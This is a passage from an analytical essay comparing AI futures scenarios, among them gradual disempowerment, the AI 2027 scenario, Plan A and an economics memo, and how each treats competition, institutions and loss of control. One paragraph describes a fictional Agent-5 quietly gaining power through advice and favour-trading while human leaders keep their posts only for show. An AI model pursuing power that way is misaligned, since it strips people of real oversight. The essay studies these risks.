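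Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in culture and government. AI could write most news and entertainment and become many people's closest companion, so ideas could spread without benefiting the people who hear them. A government could use AI for policing, administration and defence, and collect its taxes from AI companies. Changes in one system then make the others harder to correct. Rich AI companies can pay for lobbying and persuasion, a government that depends on their taxes has reason to protect them, and a public that gets its news from AI may see nothing wrong. Eventually people might be unable to change course even if they wanted to, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential catastrophe.

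One objection is that people with obedient AI could ask it for help. The trustees could tell their system to warn them if they were losing control, and voters could have better advisers than any politician has today. If these advisers were honest and competent, the scenarios could happen only if humanity ignored good advice for decades. If they were dishonest, the problem would be ordinary misalignment, which takeover scenarios already cover.

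The reply is that good advice doesn't remove competition. Every trustee may know that all funds would be safer under human control, but a fund that acts alone still loses customers. Countries have the same problem with armies. They would need an enforceable agreement, which better advice could help them reach but couldn't guarantee.

This reply works best when many companies and countries compete. A single committee, like the one in *AI 2027*, has no competitors to fear and could keep firm control of its AI. Its members would stay in power while everyone else lost it, which is elite entrenchment. Spreading AI among many owners makes this less likely, but it also increases competition and the risk that everyone gradually loses control. Plan A tries to avoid both outcomes by spreading AI widely and limiting the race by treaty.

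The middle of the race ending looks much like gradual disempowerment. Agent-5 could probably stage a coup in December 2027, but it prefers to work through existing institutions, giving good advice and trading favours. Two years later, leaders and managers still do their jobs, but only for show. An observer in 2028 would struggle to tell whether Agent-5 was gaining power because it wanted to or because people kept finding it useful.

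### Two complaints

Zvi's complaint that CitriniResearch's memo ignores loss of control applies to several economy-centred works. How serious the omission is depends on when the scenario is set and how capable its AI is. A forecast of office jobs in 2027 can reasonably leave takeover out. The memo is a borderline case, because its last scene is set six months before Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez and Cox that, under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. Someone who puts that risk at 5% could still learn a lot from a story about ownership in 2040, but the writer should mention the 5% risk.

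The opposite complaint, that takeover scenarios ignore slow institutions, is only partly true of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, military procurement is slow in 2026, and two years later the drug regulator works at record speed but still takes "excruciatingly" long. The complaint applies most strongly to the prosperity that follows, because economic growth and a robot industry depend on building sites, supply chains and millions of ordinary decisions. Special zones without the usual rules would help, but they would still need to be connected to the power grid. It is also hard to believe that a government without superintelligent advice would handle mass unemployment brilliantly on its first attempt.

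Plan A is open to the same criticism. A reader of its announcement found the treatment of politics too superficial, and asked why a president who feared superintelligence wouldn't simply nationalise AI companies that voters hated. In Alexander's account, AI forecasters give the public such convincing advice that politicians become willing to act. That might happen, but voters have ignored many good forecasts before.

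Slow institutions don't make a takeover less likely, however, if the crucial decisions are made inside a laboratory. Employees are protected when companies are slow to adopt AI, but regulators and legislatures that are slow to notice a dangerous system leave it unrestrained. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 arrives only a few weeks after the public first learns of Agent-4, and few governments have ever passed an important law that quickly.

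Job losses could give governments an earlier reason to act. In *AI 2027*, fear of unemployment is one reason the White House tightens its control over OpenBrain, and in Plan A it helps persuade China to accept a deal. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the world would be better off if AI companies "automated miscellaneous other jobs first and saved their own job for last". He thinks they are automating their own work first, in which case unemployment could still be near 4% when the most important decisions about AI have to be made.
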